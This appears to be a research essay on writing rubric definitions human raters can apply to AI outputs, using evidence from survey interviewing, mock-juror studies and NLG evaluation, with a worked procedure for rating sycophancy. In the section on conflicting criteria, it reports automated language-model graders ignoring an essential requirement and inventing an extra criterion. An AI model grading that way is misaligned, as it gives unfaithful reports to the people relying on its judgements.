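Later work suggests that the benefit of clarifying terms is not limited to the laboratory or to facts about houses. Schober and colleagues describe their results as consistent with those of Conrad and Schober (2000), who studied clarification in a national telephone sample. The published account by Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004) adds a more naturalistic study, in which respondents again understood phrases such as "living in a house" quite differently from what was intended when interviewers left them to interpret the phrases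 themselves. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, asked whether clarifying a question helps with opinions as it does with facts. The rest of the paper's title says that the benefits don't depend on the type of question either. This matters for raters because their judgements are often closer to opinions than to facts.

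### Jurors' pictures of crimes

Jurors have less help, because they must apply the legal definition a judge reads them to the evidence, usually without any discussion of what a particular phrase means. They also arrive with a picture of the crime already in mind, which influences their verdicts. *What Do You Expect?* (Smith and Studebaker, 1996) summarizes Smith's 1991 and 1993 experiments showing this. To take an invented example, someone who pictures kidnapping as a stranger seizing a child for ransom might acquit a defendant whose conduct fits the legal definition but involved neither a stranger nor a ransom.

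Smith (1993), in *When Prior Knowledge and Law Collide*, tried several ways of preventing this. The participants, all psychology students, heard taped instructions from a judge and then reached verdicts on short crime scenarios.

She first tried to keep people from picturing the crime by leaving out its name. In one experiment, 85 students judged 12 burglary scenarios, and accuracy improved somewhat. But she then tested kidnapping with 80 students and eight scenarios, and the two experiments together showed that the conflict remained. The description alone was apparently enough to make people call up their picture of the crime and use it.

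Next, Smith told 60 students not to base their verdicts on what they already knew about kidnapping, but this didn't work. In the last experiment, with 94 students, she instead gave extra instructions designed to correct their idea of kidnapping so that it matched the law. This made their verdicts more accurate.

Rubric writers can apply the difference between those two instructions by naming the particular belief that will cause errors, as in "You may think of sycophancy as flattery, but in this task compliments don't count either way." Raters told only to "disregard your own idea of sycophancy" have nothing to replace that idea with. Smith's participants were students judging brief scenarios, and a rater may see hundreds of answers, so it is uncertain how long such a correction would last. Still, her result fits the survey experiments well, because flexible interviewers also dealt with one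 specific misunderstanding at a time.

People's use of a legal term can shift depending on which other terms they can choose, even when they have its definition. *Contrasting Guilty Minds* (Mott and Solomon, 2026) reports five studies, run in 2017, in which laypeople acted as mock jurors. Under the Model Penal Code, a model set of US criminal laws, a person causes a harm "knowingly" if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it, and "recklessly" if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. Participants were less likely to say that someone had caused a harm "knowingly" when they could choose "recklessly" instead, whether or not they had received the legal definitions.

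If people were applying only the definition of "knowingly", the other word on the form should make no difference, because the facts of the case either meet the definition or don't. In another of the studies, participants said "knowingly" less often even when "recklessly" merely appeared in the instructions and they had no way to apply it. So jurors using "knowingly" to register blame when it is the only word available can't fully explain the effect.

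How raters use a label may depend on which other labels the rubric offers. Raters who can mark an answer only as "sycophantic" or "not sycophantic" may use the first label for anything ingratiating. Adding a separate label for "excessive praise" might narrow their use of "sycophantic" and bring it closer to the stipulated definition, even though that definition hasn't changed. Deleting a label halfway through a project could have the opposite effect.

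### Expecting a technical meaning

The evidence so far suggests that people are rather attached to ordinary meanings, but there is a substantial finding on the other side. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2023) reports five studies, with 4,365 participants, that tested the assumption, common among American judges, that the public takes the words of a law in their ordinary sense. Participants paid close attention to the kind of text they were reading and regularly took terms in law to have technical legal meanings. The published claim is that people take phrases this way and "not only" in the ordinary sense, so they don't treat every word in a statute as a term of art.

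Tobia and colleagues found that how people interpret a term depends on whether it appears in a law and whether it is an ordinary or a legal term. Some legal terms, such as "habeas corpus", have no everyday counterpart, while others, such as "intent" and "reasonable", could carry either an ordinary or a technical sense. People also think legal experts know what legal terms mean, and they defer to those experts.

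Encouragingly for rubric authors, raters may be quite willing to accept that "harmful" has a special meaning in a company's guidelines, particularly if the document looks official. The terms to worry about seem to be familiar words like "helpful", "harmful" and "supported", because raters may not think to look them up as they would an unfamiliar technical word.

However, raters who expect a term to have a technical meaning may not know that meaning, or may know it and not apply it. Smith's participants had every reason to think that a judge was giving them the legal meaning of kidnapping, but their own picture of kidnapping still affected their verdicts. Outside law, Hampton, Dubois and Yeh varied whether people sorted things into categories for a technical or a practical purpose. The purpose generally did not change how broadly people applied a category or how closely their decisions followed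 an item's typicality, and a technical purpose did not lead them to draw sharper lines. A heading such as "Official definitions" is therefore unlikely to be enough to make raters apply the technical meanings.

*Legal concepts and legal expertise* (2024) comes closer to separating expectation from knowledge. In its experiment, 774 people in four groups (laypeople, law students, other students and US judges) rated how intentional someone's action seemed, in either an ordinary or a legal context.

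| Group | Ordinary context | Legal context |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 3.69 | 3.05 |
| Law students | 4.48 | 3.96 |
| Laypeople | 5.03 | 5.04 |
| Other students | 4.54 | 4.97 |

Judges and law students gave lower ratings in the legal context, which suggests that they had a separate legal concept and switched to it. Laypeople gave the same ratings in both contexts. The other students' ratings were slightly higher in the legal context, but the difference could be due to chance. So a layperson may well believe that "intentionally" has a special meaning in court and still have only one concept to apply there.

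The comparison doesn't prove that legal training caused the difference, because people who study law might already have differed from others, though the contrast between law students and other students makes this less likely. Researchers also disagree about how completely experts stop using the everyday concept. In the 2024 experiment, the combined ratings of judges and law students were almost identical for moderate and severe harms (3.91 and 3.87). But *How Much Harm Does It Take?* (2025) discusses a 2017 report by Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde that legal experts judged intention differently depending on how harmful the side effects were, contrary to the legal concept used in many criminal law systems.

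Training will probably give raters a second concept alongside the everyday one, but they will still need a cue to use it. Hiring experts from another field does not avoid this problem. A lawyer may read "intent" in its legal sense even when the word has a different meaning in the rubric, and can be as confident in that reading as other raters are in the everyday one.

### Why people fall back on the everyday sense

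None of these experiments fully explains why reversion happens. There are at least four plausible causes, and they call for different remedies.

People often classify something by comparing it with cases they remember. The textbook chapter *Theories of Concept Representation* describes a theory in which a person adds up an object's similarity to the remembered members of each category and picks the category with the highest total. Close similarity to a well-remembered object has a large effect on classification, and the chapter cites as evidence a 1991 experiment in which Allen and Brooks taught people a rule for sorting items. On this account, a rater can know the definition of "sycophantic" and still be inclined to apply the word to a gushing answer because it resembles flattery the rater remembers. Smith's experiments fit this explanation best, since correcting people's mental picture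 of a category worked and warning them not to use it did not.

A rater's idea of the typical case could also affect what they notice. Smith and Studebaker asked whether jurors' ideas about a crime act as expectations while they take in the evidence, in addition to affecting the verdict. If the same happens with raters, one who expects sycophancy to come with praise might skim an answer that has none and miss that it repeats the user's mistake.

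A simpler explanation is that checking a definition takes time, and raters who think they already know a word see no reason to do it. This differs from the carelessness of the contractor who told Cox about choosing answers at random. Random choices produce errors on every kind of item, but raters who rely on the everyday meaning will do well wherever it gives the right answer.

Raters may also forget a definition they have read. *Real Jurors' Understanding of the Law in Real Cases* cites a 1987 experiment by Smith in which jurors who received the judge's instructions both before and after the trial understood them better, and applied them better to the facts, than jurors who received them only once. Forgetting could explain this result, but hearing the instructions twice may instead have helped jurors understand them in the first place. Forgetting can't explain the results of Ross and colleagues'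 experiment, because the definition appeared above every tweet.

Finally, some raters may understand the definition and reject it. A rater who thinks lavish praise is obviously sycophantic may find the rubric's classification of the warm correction absurd and label it the other way. Participants in Ross and colleagues' study showed little sign of this, at least on banning, where the answers of those who saw Twitter's rule closely matched their judgments about hate speech. But raters who care more about a term, or who think the company defined it to suit itself, might behave differently.

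Each explanation makes predictions that a developer can check.

| Cause | Where errors should appear | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a typical case | Items that closely resemble the everyday picture but fall outside the definition, and items inside it that look nothing like the picture | Correcting the picture feature by feature |
| Saving effort | Fast ratings, long answers, the end of a shift | More time per item, or a question that makes raters consult the definition |
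| Forgetting | More errors the longer ago a rater last read the definition | Showing the definition again |
| Disagreement | Items on which the rubric's verdict seems wrong to the rater, especially among raters who object to the definition | Giving the reason for the definition, or assigning those raters to other work |

After a rater labels an item, asking which label the rubric would require can help the developer identify disagreement. A rater who disagrees with the rubric's definition can often give the rubric's label and explain why they disagree with it, while one who forgot the definition will probably repeat the same wrong answer.

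The causes can also combine. A tired rater may rely more on the typical case, and a rater who finds a definition silly may try less hard to remember it. A developer who sees raters revert to the everyday sense should therefore be wary of choosing a remedy from the pattern of errors alone, and should test it on a few raters first.

### A pre-test

A developer can find many of the risky terms before collecting any feedback data, but ordinary pre-testing may not be enough. The agencies had pre-tested all 12 of Conrad and Schober's survey questions, some extensively, and respondents still got most of the complicated cases wrong. A plausible reason is that people who misread a familiar word find the question clear, so they report no confusion when asked.

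The terms that most need attention are common words that the rubric uses in a narrower, broader or otherwise different sense, and that affect many verdicts. Rare technical words are usually a lower priority.

Before anyone sees the rubric, its writers can ask a group of people like the eventual raters what each term means to them. For "sycophantic", they might ask what would make someone call a chatbot's answer sycophantic, then ask for one example that qualifies and one that nearly does. More pointed questions can come afterwards, such as whether an answer could be sycophantic without containing any praise. Asking these first would suggest the rubric's definition to the group.

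The next step is to compare the replies with the stipulated definition, feature by feature. Campanelli, Rothgeb and Martin (1989), in *The Role of Respondent Comprehension and Interviewer Knowledge*, compared people's understanding of key terms in a US labour survey with the official definitions, and found that they defined some concepts too broadly and others too narrowly. The everyday sense of a single term can also be too broad in some respects and too narrow in others, as that of "sycophantic" is for the invented rubric.

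Campanelli and colleagues found that the most troublesome errors were those that interviewers and respondents shared. An interviewer who had the same misunderstanding as a respondent could hardly have corrected it. The people who will supervise raters and answer their questions should therefore go through this step too.

A dictionary can suggest how raters might understand a term, but the developer still has to interview them. In experiments reported in *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia compared people's judgements with two tools that lawyers use to find ordinary meaning, dictionaries and data on how often people use a word in various ways. Neither tool reliably matched those judgements. Dictionary definitions tended to lead readers to broad interpretations, and usage data tended to lead them to typical cases.

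People can use a word differently from how they define it, so the next step is to have them judge answers. Each term needs several divergence items, where the everyday and rubric meanings lead to different judgments, covering both directions. For "sycophantic", these would be warm answers that correct the user and cold answers that accept the user's error, on different topics so that nobody has to know about the Great Wall in particular. The test also needs control items on which the two meanings agree. Borderline cases belong in a separate set, since a wrong answer there may mean only that the case is difficult.

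One way to test a term is to split a fresh group of people at random and give only half of them the definition, exactly as raters will see it. It is better to leave out people who have already written their own definition, because putting it into words might strengthen their attachment to it. Both halves judge the same answers using all the labels in the real rubric, because Mott and Solomon's results suggest that a neighbouring label can change how people use a word.

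| Most people without the definition | Most people with it | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Give the everyday answer | Give the stipulated answer | The meanings differ and raters apply the definition |
| Give the everyday answer | Give the everyday answer | Reversion, or people who never read the definition |
| Give the stipulated answer | Give the stipulated answer | The author was wrong about the everyday meaning, and this isn't a divergence item |
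| Disagree with one another | Disagree with one another | A borderline case, or a definition that fails to settle it |

People who haven't been given the definition are needed to show that the author has guessed the everyday meaning correctly. Without them, a developer may assume a misunderstanding that hardly anyone has. Control items are also worth including, though they take a few more minutes. People who fail both the control items and the divergence items have some problem other than reversion, and may just not be paying attention.

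A small group will usually reveal a common misreading. If 30% of potential raters would read a term in its everyday sense despite the definition, the chance that ten people picked at random include none of them is $0.7^{10}$, about 3%. If only 10% would, the chance is $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, so a developer who worries about rarer misreadings needs to test more people. These figures assume that someone who misreads the term does so consistently enough for a few items to reveal it.

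People who have just read a definition may apply it well, then drift back towards the everyday sense after a week of other work. A single session can't detect this. For very important terms, the developer can test the same people again some days later with new divergence items, showing the definition again to only half of them. If only the people without the reminder have got worse, forgetting is a likely cause, and keeping the definition on the screen may be enough to fix it.

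## Writing a definition that raters can apply

Terms that raters are likely to misread need definitions, but researchers have often not provided them. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 in which people had judged texts, mostly computer-generated ones. They counted 478 evaluations, each of a single quality. For 279 they found no definition of the quality, and for 311 they found no record of the question the evaluators had answered.

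The papers used 204 names for what Howcroft and colleagues judged to be 71 distinct qualities. "Readability" also meant different things in different papers. Even specialists couldn't reliably work out afterwards what an evaluation had measured. When nine of the researchers separately matched the evaluations in ten papers to standard names for qualities, their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12), although some of the disagreement arose because they could match one name to several qualities.

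*Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) lists several meanings of "fluency", a word that seems to need no definition. One dictionary defines it as using a language "easily, well, and quickly". Some researchers asked whether a chatbot's answers were grammatical and sounded natural, and others asked whether the language seemed accurate. A stiff but correct sentence would score well on accuracy but badly on naturalness.

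Papers published since then use criteria that earlier lists did not include. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract criteria from papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. They started from a list of 111 qualities and had to add six. They also found that software for merging similar names tended to combine "factual correctness" with "factual consistency", although an answer can be consistent with a source that is wrong.

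### What a poor rubric does to capable raters

A clear definition can still direct raters to the wrong thing. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two people with experience in evaluating language models chose the better of two answers on 100 items. Their choices matched the reference labels 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by experts, but only 61.0% of the time with rubrics generated by Google's Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini's own accuracy also fell, from 83.0% to 54.0%.

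The test was very small, with two raters and 100 items. Sampling error at 61% is about 10 percentage points either way, which can't explain a gap of 31 points, but two people can't represent raters in general. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the two agreed or which rubrics the raters used first, so memory of the items could have affected the second round. The researchers also chose items on which appearances mislead, for instance because the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary items.

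One item from the same collection shows how a rubric can mislead. A user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The expert rubric required an answer to identify the missing rate and ask for it. The generated rubric rewarded a correct calculation, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%. A rater could understand the wording of either rubric and apply it, so the experiment is better evidence about how to choose criteria than about how to phrase them.

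The experts wrote their criteria before seeing any answers, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to an answer they already liked. Each rubric had between 2 and 10 yes/no items, with one requirement per item. Two people drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer combined the drafts and removed anything subjective or ambiguous. An author who defines a term for thousands of prompts will need to look at some answers, because nobody can foresee every difficult case. The author can still write the first draft before seeing any answers.

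### Keeping or replacing the familiar word

A rubric author can redefine a familiar word or use a label with less everyday meaning. There isn't much evidence about which works better. Leaving out the name of the crime only partly helped Smith's mock jurors, apparently because the description still brought the crime to mind. "Endorses a claim because the user holds it" doesn't sound much like flattery, so dropping the word "sycophantic" might work better than dropping "kidnapping" did.

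A meaningless label such as "fault type 2" doesn't help raters remember the definition. A short description, such as "defers to the user's claim", seems a better compromise. If the pre-test shows that nearly everyone already reads a word as the author intends, the author has no reason to replace it.

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) chose the word "interpretable" for text whose meaning a rater can make out, because they thought it clearer than "meaningful" or "sensible". In machine learning, "interpretability" usually concerns how a model works, but their raters typically didn't know that usage. The researchers did not test this choice by comparing labels experimentally. A team that hired engineers as raters might need a different word.

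Raters don't have to see the researchers' name for the quality they are rating. Rashkin and colleagues measured what they call "Attributable to Identified Sources" by asking raters whether a source document "fully supported" the information in an answer. Similarly, a developer could label its results "sycophancy" without showing raters the word.

### Turning "supported" into two questions

The same study shows how to split a vague quality into separate judgements and tie each to something a rater can observe. Researchers had long asked whether generated text was faithful to its sources, but worded the question differently from study to study. Rashkin and colleagues began with a formal definition. In its simplest form, a statement $s$ is attributable to a source $P$ if an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to $P$, $s$".

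Many answers don't make sense on their own, so the full definition first requires paraphrasing the answer as a statement that makes sense without the question. Suppose a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". The paraphrase is "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released". A source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date supports this statement, although the rater has to do the subtraction.

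Raters didn't have to learn the formal definition. They answered two yes/no questions in a fixed order:

1. With the source hidden, is all of the information in the answer interpretable?
2. If so, and with the source now visible, does the source fully support all of it?

The order matters because a reader who can see the source may use it to fill gaps in the answer, such as an unclear "he". The researchers found that hiding the source was crucial for getting strict judgements on the first question, though they don't give figures. For the second question, raters put "according to the news article" in front of a summary and considered whether the result was accurate. Misleading wording, missing context and small changes of detail counted against an answer. Raters could flag broken items instead of answering yes or no.

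Neither question requires a rater to know whether a statement is true. That makes the judgement easier to check, but an answer that faithfully repeats a bad source will pass. The researchers accept this and leave source quality to a separate evaluation.

Five raters judged each item. Their agreement, as Krippendorff's alpha, was as follows.

| Type of text | Interpretable | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|
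| Answers to questions in a conversation | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Conversation based on Wikipedia | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions of tables | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| News summaries | 0.46 | 0.69 |

All four figures for support fall in Krippendorff's range for tentative conclusions, which is respectable for a difficult judgement. The 0.60 understates how often raters agreed, because nearly all the answers in that set were interpretable and pairs of raters gave the same verdict 93% of the time.

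The wording alone may not explain these results, because the nine raters also worked full time, were trained for this task, and received feedback after a pilot. There was also no comparison group that answered a single vague question about faithfulness. Still, the second question seems to have measured something real. In one set of conversations, raters found full support for 87–88% of the interpretable answers from models that had been trained on the task and given the source document, but for only 22–25% of those from similarly trained models that had not seen it.

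Two of the researchers also rated 50 items from each of two tasks. They agreed with the raters on support for 86% of the news summaries, but on interpretability for only 60%. In the conversations, alpha for support was 0.76 among the raters and 0.54 between raters and researchers. Many of those disagreements concerned names. If an answer mentioned John Mayer and the source said only "Mayer", the raters tended to accept that they were the same person, while the researchers were stricter. The raters were instructed not to assume anything beyond the text, but evidently it wasn't clear how strictly to apply this, and an added line about surnames might have clarified it.

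Other researchers have since reused the pair of questions. For *Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (2023), three raters judged each answer, and the researchers labelled it attributable if at least two said yes. Splitting a judgement across raters or questions always requires a rule like this for combining the results. The original study treated an answer as unsupported if any part of it was unsupported.

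*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for documenting experiments, can help an author decide where to split a term into separate questions. It covers whether a criterion concerns only the form of a text, whether raters can judge the text on its own or must compare it with the input, and whether more of the quality is always better. "Sycophantic", as defined, concerns what an answer endorses, and raters must compare the answer with the user's message. A compliment is mostly a matter of form, so it belongs in another question.

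A definition can split categories too finely. Howcroft and colleagues at first had annotators distinguish several lengths and types of output text, and alpha for this attribute was no higher than 0.30 in their second test. Merging those categories into a single one called "text" raised it to 1.00, because the annotators had agreed that the outputs were texts but not on what kind. If nobody needs the finer distinction, dropping it saves a lot of trouble, though perfect agreement is easy to reach on a category as broad as "text".

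### Saying what doesn't count

A short definition usually handles obvious cases and leaves raters to decide the others for themselves. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), an early DeepMind study of toxic text, documents this well. It defined "toxic" roughly as rude and likely to make someone leave a discussion, much like the definition in Díaz and colleagues' invented tweet project. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each text, which consisted of a human-written prompt and a machine-written continuation. Agreement between raters, measured by alpha, was 0.48.

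The instructions settled some difficult cases by telling raters to judge only the machine's words, but in the context of the prompt. If a prompt insulted an invented people called Aberwakans and the machine then praised their folk songs, the praise did not count as toxic. If a prompt began by denying that poor people deserved something and the machine added "to live in nice houses", the addition counted as toxic because it completed an insult, even though it looked harmless by itself.

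Welbl and colleagues later listed nine kinds of text for which raters had found the instructions ambiguous:

- text with too little context to judge
- neutral reporting on war, crime and other sensitive subjects
- quotation of toxic text, even to disagree with it
- sarcasm and satire
- discriminatory political opinions
- rudeness to hateful groups, such as Nazis
- reclaimed slurs, when the author's identity is unknown or the author is a machine
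- sexually explicit or flirtatious text, including sex education
- text that is only partly comprehensible

An author may not need nine new rules for these cases. Quotation and neutral reporting both repeat or describe something nasty without endorsing it, so one line could cover them and perhaps satire too. Rudeness to Nazis and polite discrimination raise a different problem, because the definition tests both whether a comment is rude and whether it is likely to drive people away. An insult to Nazis is rude but may not drive many people away, while a politely worded discriminatory opinion might. The author has to decide which test matters more.

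The researchers resolve at least one of these cases elsewhere in the paper, where they argue that a language model has no identity and shouldn't use reclaimed slurs. Their printed instructions contain no such rule, so raters had to guess.

Welbl and colleagues expected clarifying the nine cases to increase agreement, but they did not test this. They also thought experts might still disagree under a better definition. This seems right, since a rule against satire doesn't help a rater who can't tell whether a text is satirical.

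Raters seldom reported their doubts about toxicity on the rating form. Only about 1% of labels were "not sure", although the instructions told raters to choose "I'm not sure" when in doubt. Survey respondents were similarly reluctant to ask what a familiar word meant. An "unsure" button is therefore a poor way to find gaps in a definition. Rashkin and colleagues had raters collect difficult cases as they worked, ruled on them, and added the recurring ones to the guidelines.

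If a definition excludes some content, the rubric may need another term to cover it. Welbl and colleagues point out that many products should avoid sexual content even if it isn't toxic, and that false medical information can be harmful without meeting any usual definition of toxicity. A rater who sees something clearly bad and has nowhere to report it may be tempted to use the closest label, even if it doesn't fit.

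### Saying which criterion wins

When a definition has several criteria, some answers will satisfy one and fail another. Zhang and colleagues describe how automated graders handled such cases, even with expert-written rubrics. One rubric required an answer to name a real NFL quarterback and to be in screenplay format. Neither answer named a real quarterback, so the grader counted the requirements each answer met and chose the one that met four out of five. Another grader noted that an answer failed a requirement for complete, usable code but still preferred it because its explanation was better. A grader also made up an extra criterion when two answers met every requirement and the rubric had no rule for ties.

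These were language models, but people could easily do the same. Adding up points is risky when a requirement is essential. If a rubric has five criteria with equal weight, an answer that fails the only essential one can still score 80%. The author can avoid this by stating that any answer that fails that criterion fails overall.

Experts may also get the weights wrong. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria. A language model playing five expert characters decided which criteria were essential, so this is a disagreement between human rubric writers and a model, and the rubric writers may sometimes have been right. Most of the researchers work for Snorkel AI, a company that sells AI training data.

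The order of priority sometimes depends on what the ratings are for. OpenAI's InstructGPT team put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in its final evaluations. This can work if raters know which order applies to their task.

A rule for doubtful cases also sets a priority between mistakes. Welbl and colleagues told raters to select a category such as "insult" when in doubt, which favours flagging too much over flagging too little. For the overall toxicity rating, raters in doubt were told to choose "I'm not sure". Whoever writes the definition should choose the default according to which mistake would do more damage.

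Aich and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can find problems like these in a draft. They list nine common faults, including subjective language, missing criteria, redundancy and items that combine several requirements, and they planted eight of them, one at a time, in 60 expert-written rubrics. They then showed the altered rubrics and the originals to Claude Opus 4.8. It gave the correct diagnosis 56.7% of the time but recognized only 18% of the originals as sound, so an author who relied on it would waste a lot of time on false alarms.

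A statistical classifier did better, at 75.0%, but it could compare each damaged rubric with its original, which an author can't do with a first draft. One of its measures also improved when the researchers merged separate criteria, because the combined items appeared more relevant to the task. A developer who tuned a rubric to that measure could therefore end up combining criteria that should be separate.

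### How long a definition should be

Each of these choices tends to make a definition longer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) says that vague criteria can lead to low agreement, but that well-specified human evaluation has drawbacks too. Raters need more time to read a long definition and may not remember all of it.

Adding words to a definition can also change the term's meaning. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) gives four descriptions of fluency that its researchers wrote to test automated graders. The shortest covers only whether the text "is fluent", which is too circular to help a rater. A simplified version covers whether individual sentences are grammatical and well written. The detailed version adds repetition, unclear meaning, unfamiliar phrases and complex syntax. A text that repeats one perfect sentence four times could pass the simplified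 version and fail the detailed one. A writer who only wants to clarify a definition should check that each addition doesn't change the rating of cases that were already clear.

Automated graders benefit from more good criteria. When Zhang and colleagues gave one version of Gemini random selections from the expert rubrics, its accuracy rose from 75.4% with two items to 85.3% with eight. Generating more rubrics automatically didn't produce a similar gain, so the benefit came from the content of the expert items. The result may not carry over to human raters, who can tire of reading eight items for every answer by the end of a shift.

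A definition's relevance may matter more to people than its length. Survey respondents who heard only the parts of a definition that were irrelevant to their case did little better than those who heard none. A long definition is easier to use if raters can skip most of it, so it helps to arrange it as a series of questions that lets raters stop once they reach an answer. Raters also seem to get faster with practice. Rashkin and colleagues' raters averaged 137 seconds per conversational item when the main work began and 73 seconds by the end. Some of that speedup could have come from less careful reading, although the team's internal audits of small samples found few errors.

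A reasonable policy is to add a line to the definition only if it changes the verdict on a kind of answer that raters will see fairly often. Rulings on rare cases can go in a searchable list, so they don't make the definition harder to use.

### A decision procedure for "sycophantic"

The invented rubric's one-line definition is endorsing a claim because the user holds it, whatever the tone. This covers the flat answer about the Great Wall, but raters have to guess what counts as endorsing, and they have no way to check whether the user's belief is the reason for the endorsement.

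A longer definition could drop the word "sycophantic" and ask raters whether an answer defers to the user's claim. Before rating begins, the developer would have the same model answer a neutral version of the prompt five times, so that raters can compare those answers with the one they are rating. The neutral prompt keeps any evidence the user offered and removes only the sign that the user believes the claim. If the user asks about their own poem, for example, the neutral prompt leaves out who wrote it.

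| Line in the procedure | Case it settles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the claim that the user treats as true, including any opinion of the user's own work. If there isn't one, mark "no claim" and stop. | A request for a packing list for a trip to the wall | No claim |
| 2. Ignore compliments and warmth. Report gushing under "excessive praise". | The warm answer that corrects the user | No, with the praise reported separately |
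| 3. Would "According to this answer, [the claim]" be a fair report? If not, mark "no" and stop. | "Many people believe the wall is visible from the Moon" | No |
| 3a. Count an answer that leans towards the claim or relies on it without stating it. | An answer that calls the wall "arguably" visible, or one that recommends a lens for photographing it from the Moon | Go on to line 4 |
| 3b. If the answer both supports and rejects the claim, go by its final position. | An answer that opens with "You're right" and ends by explaining that nobody can see the wall from there | No |
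| 4. Open the five comparison answers. If three or more support the claim as strongly, mark "no". Otherwise mark "yes". | A user who correctly says that the wall is in China, and the cold answer that accepts the myth | No for the first, yes for the second |

Line 2 states the specific belief that would cause errors, as the instructions that worked for Smith's jurors did. Line 3 uses the "according to" test. Raters don't see the comparison answers until line 4 because a rater who already knew the model's neutral view might read more or less agreement into an ambiguous answer. Rashkin and colleagues hid the source for the same reason.

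The procedure is about 100 words long, while the original was 17. Most raters will stop early on most answers, but those who reach line 4 have five more texts to read. To avoid this extra reading, the developer could have other raters apply line 3 to the comparison answers, without saying which version of the prompt produced each one, and then calculate the result. Raters would then judge only what an answer supports, without having to think about sycophancy. This needs more ratings, though the developer could reuse the comparison ratings for every answer to the same prompt.

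Line 4 only approximates "because", since a model's answers vary by chance and the threshold of three out of five is arbitrary. If the model repeats the myth regardless of who is asking, its answer gets a "no" here and must fail on accuracy instead. This follows from the definition but will surprise raters, so the rubric should mention it.

The rubric's author still has to make some policy decisions. Suppose a chatbot is noncommittal when asked neutrally whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but agrees when the user says it does. The procedure gives a "yes". Some developers would want that result, while others would add a line to exclude matters of taste. A rubric with an overall score also needs a rule for how a "yes" affects that score. On a seven-point scale, for instance, the author might cap any answer that defers to a false claim at 3, so that good formatting can't lift it above a clumsy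 correction.

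## Choosing worked examples

The procedure for "sycophantic" counts an answer that "leans towards" the user's claim, but raters may wonder how far it has to lean. Suppose an answer about seeing the Great Wall from space reads "There's something to that, although astronauts disagree." Raters could argue either way, and a longer definition of "lean" would probably start new arguments about its own wording. A worked example, which is a sample answer with its correct label, can resolve the disagreement. If the rubric writer labels this answer as supporting the claim, raters know that this much leaning is enough and can give the same label to any answer that leans further.

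Examples can also show raters how to weigh conflicting features. If a user believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, an answer might accurately explain how narrow the wall is and how far away the Moon is, then close with "so you're quite right." Most of the answer corrects the user, but under the procedure raters label it by its final position. A rater who has seen one such answer with its label is less likely to judge others by how much of the text corrects the user.

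Raters also need worked examples to compare new answers with. Someone new to the rubric remembers only everyday cases of sycophancy, such as a colleague who flatters the boss, and these are less suitable for comparison.

A single example can't show which feature the label refers to. A rater who sees "sycophantic" beside a short, flat, false answer that agrees with the user could think the label refers to any of those four features. Raters therefore also need the definition, and the rubric writer has to choose examples that rule out the wrong explanations.

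### Typical, borderline and contrasting cases

A typical example is an obvious member of the category. For "sycophantic", that would be a gushing answer that accepts the user's error. This is a poor choice because a rater who thinks the word means flattery would give the answer the same label, so the example would seem to confirm that belief.

A borderline example should come with a reason for its label, because a rater who can easily imagine the opposite label won't learn much from the label alone. For the answer about astronauts, the reason could be "'There's something to that' gives the claim some support, and nothing later withdraws it."

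A contrast pair is two answers that differ only in the feature the definition depends on, so only that feature can explain why their labels differ. An author can also pair two answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature and have the same label. The invented rubric needs both kinds because raters have to start looking for endorsement and stop counting tone. In the examples below, the user says that the wall is visible from the Moon, and all five comparison answers reject the claim.

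| What varies | Answer | Defers to the user's claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "What a brilliant question! You have a real eye for history. Nobody can see the wall from the Moon." | No |
| Tone | "Nobody can see the wall from the Moon." | No |
| Endorsement | "Nobody can see the wall from the Moon." | No |
| Endorsement | "People can see the wall from the Moon." | Yes |

The two pairs share an answer, so raters read only three answers. These include a warm correction and a cold acceptance, which are the two kinds of divergence item.

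Only the false answer in the table gets a "yes", so raters might wrongly conclude that the rubric is about accuracy. To prevent this, the author can show the false answer again with five comparison answers that all repeat the myth. Its label is now "no", because the model makes the same mistake whoever is asking. Since the same answer has received both labels, raters can see that the difference comes from the comparison answers.

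### Examples for human raters

Borderline examples seem to help people more than examples picked at random. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) tested this with image labelling on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers searched the internet for images whose correct label seemed unclear under the instructions, and named the concept that made each one unclear. For the question "Is there a dog in this image?", such an image might show a wolf or a wax model. The people running the task then labelled some of these images and added them to the instructions. Across six labelling tasks, the method improved accuracy, and workers did better with key ambiguous examples than with random ones.

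The search also shows rubric authors doubtful cases they might not otherwise hear about, since raters seldom report their own doubts. Workers whose job is to find such cases can report them without admitting to any confusion.

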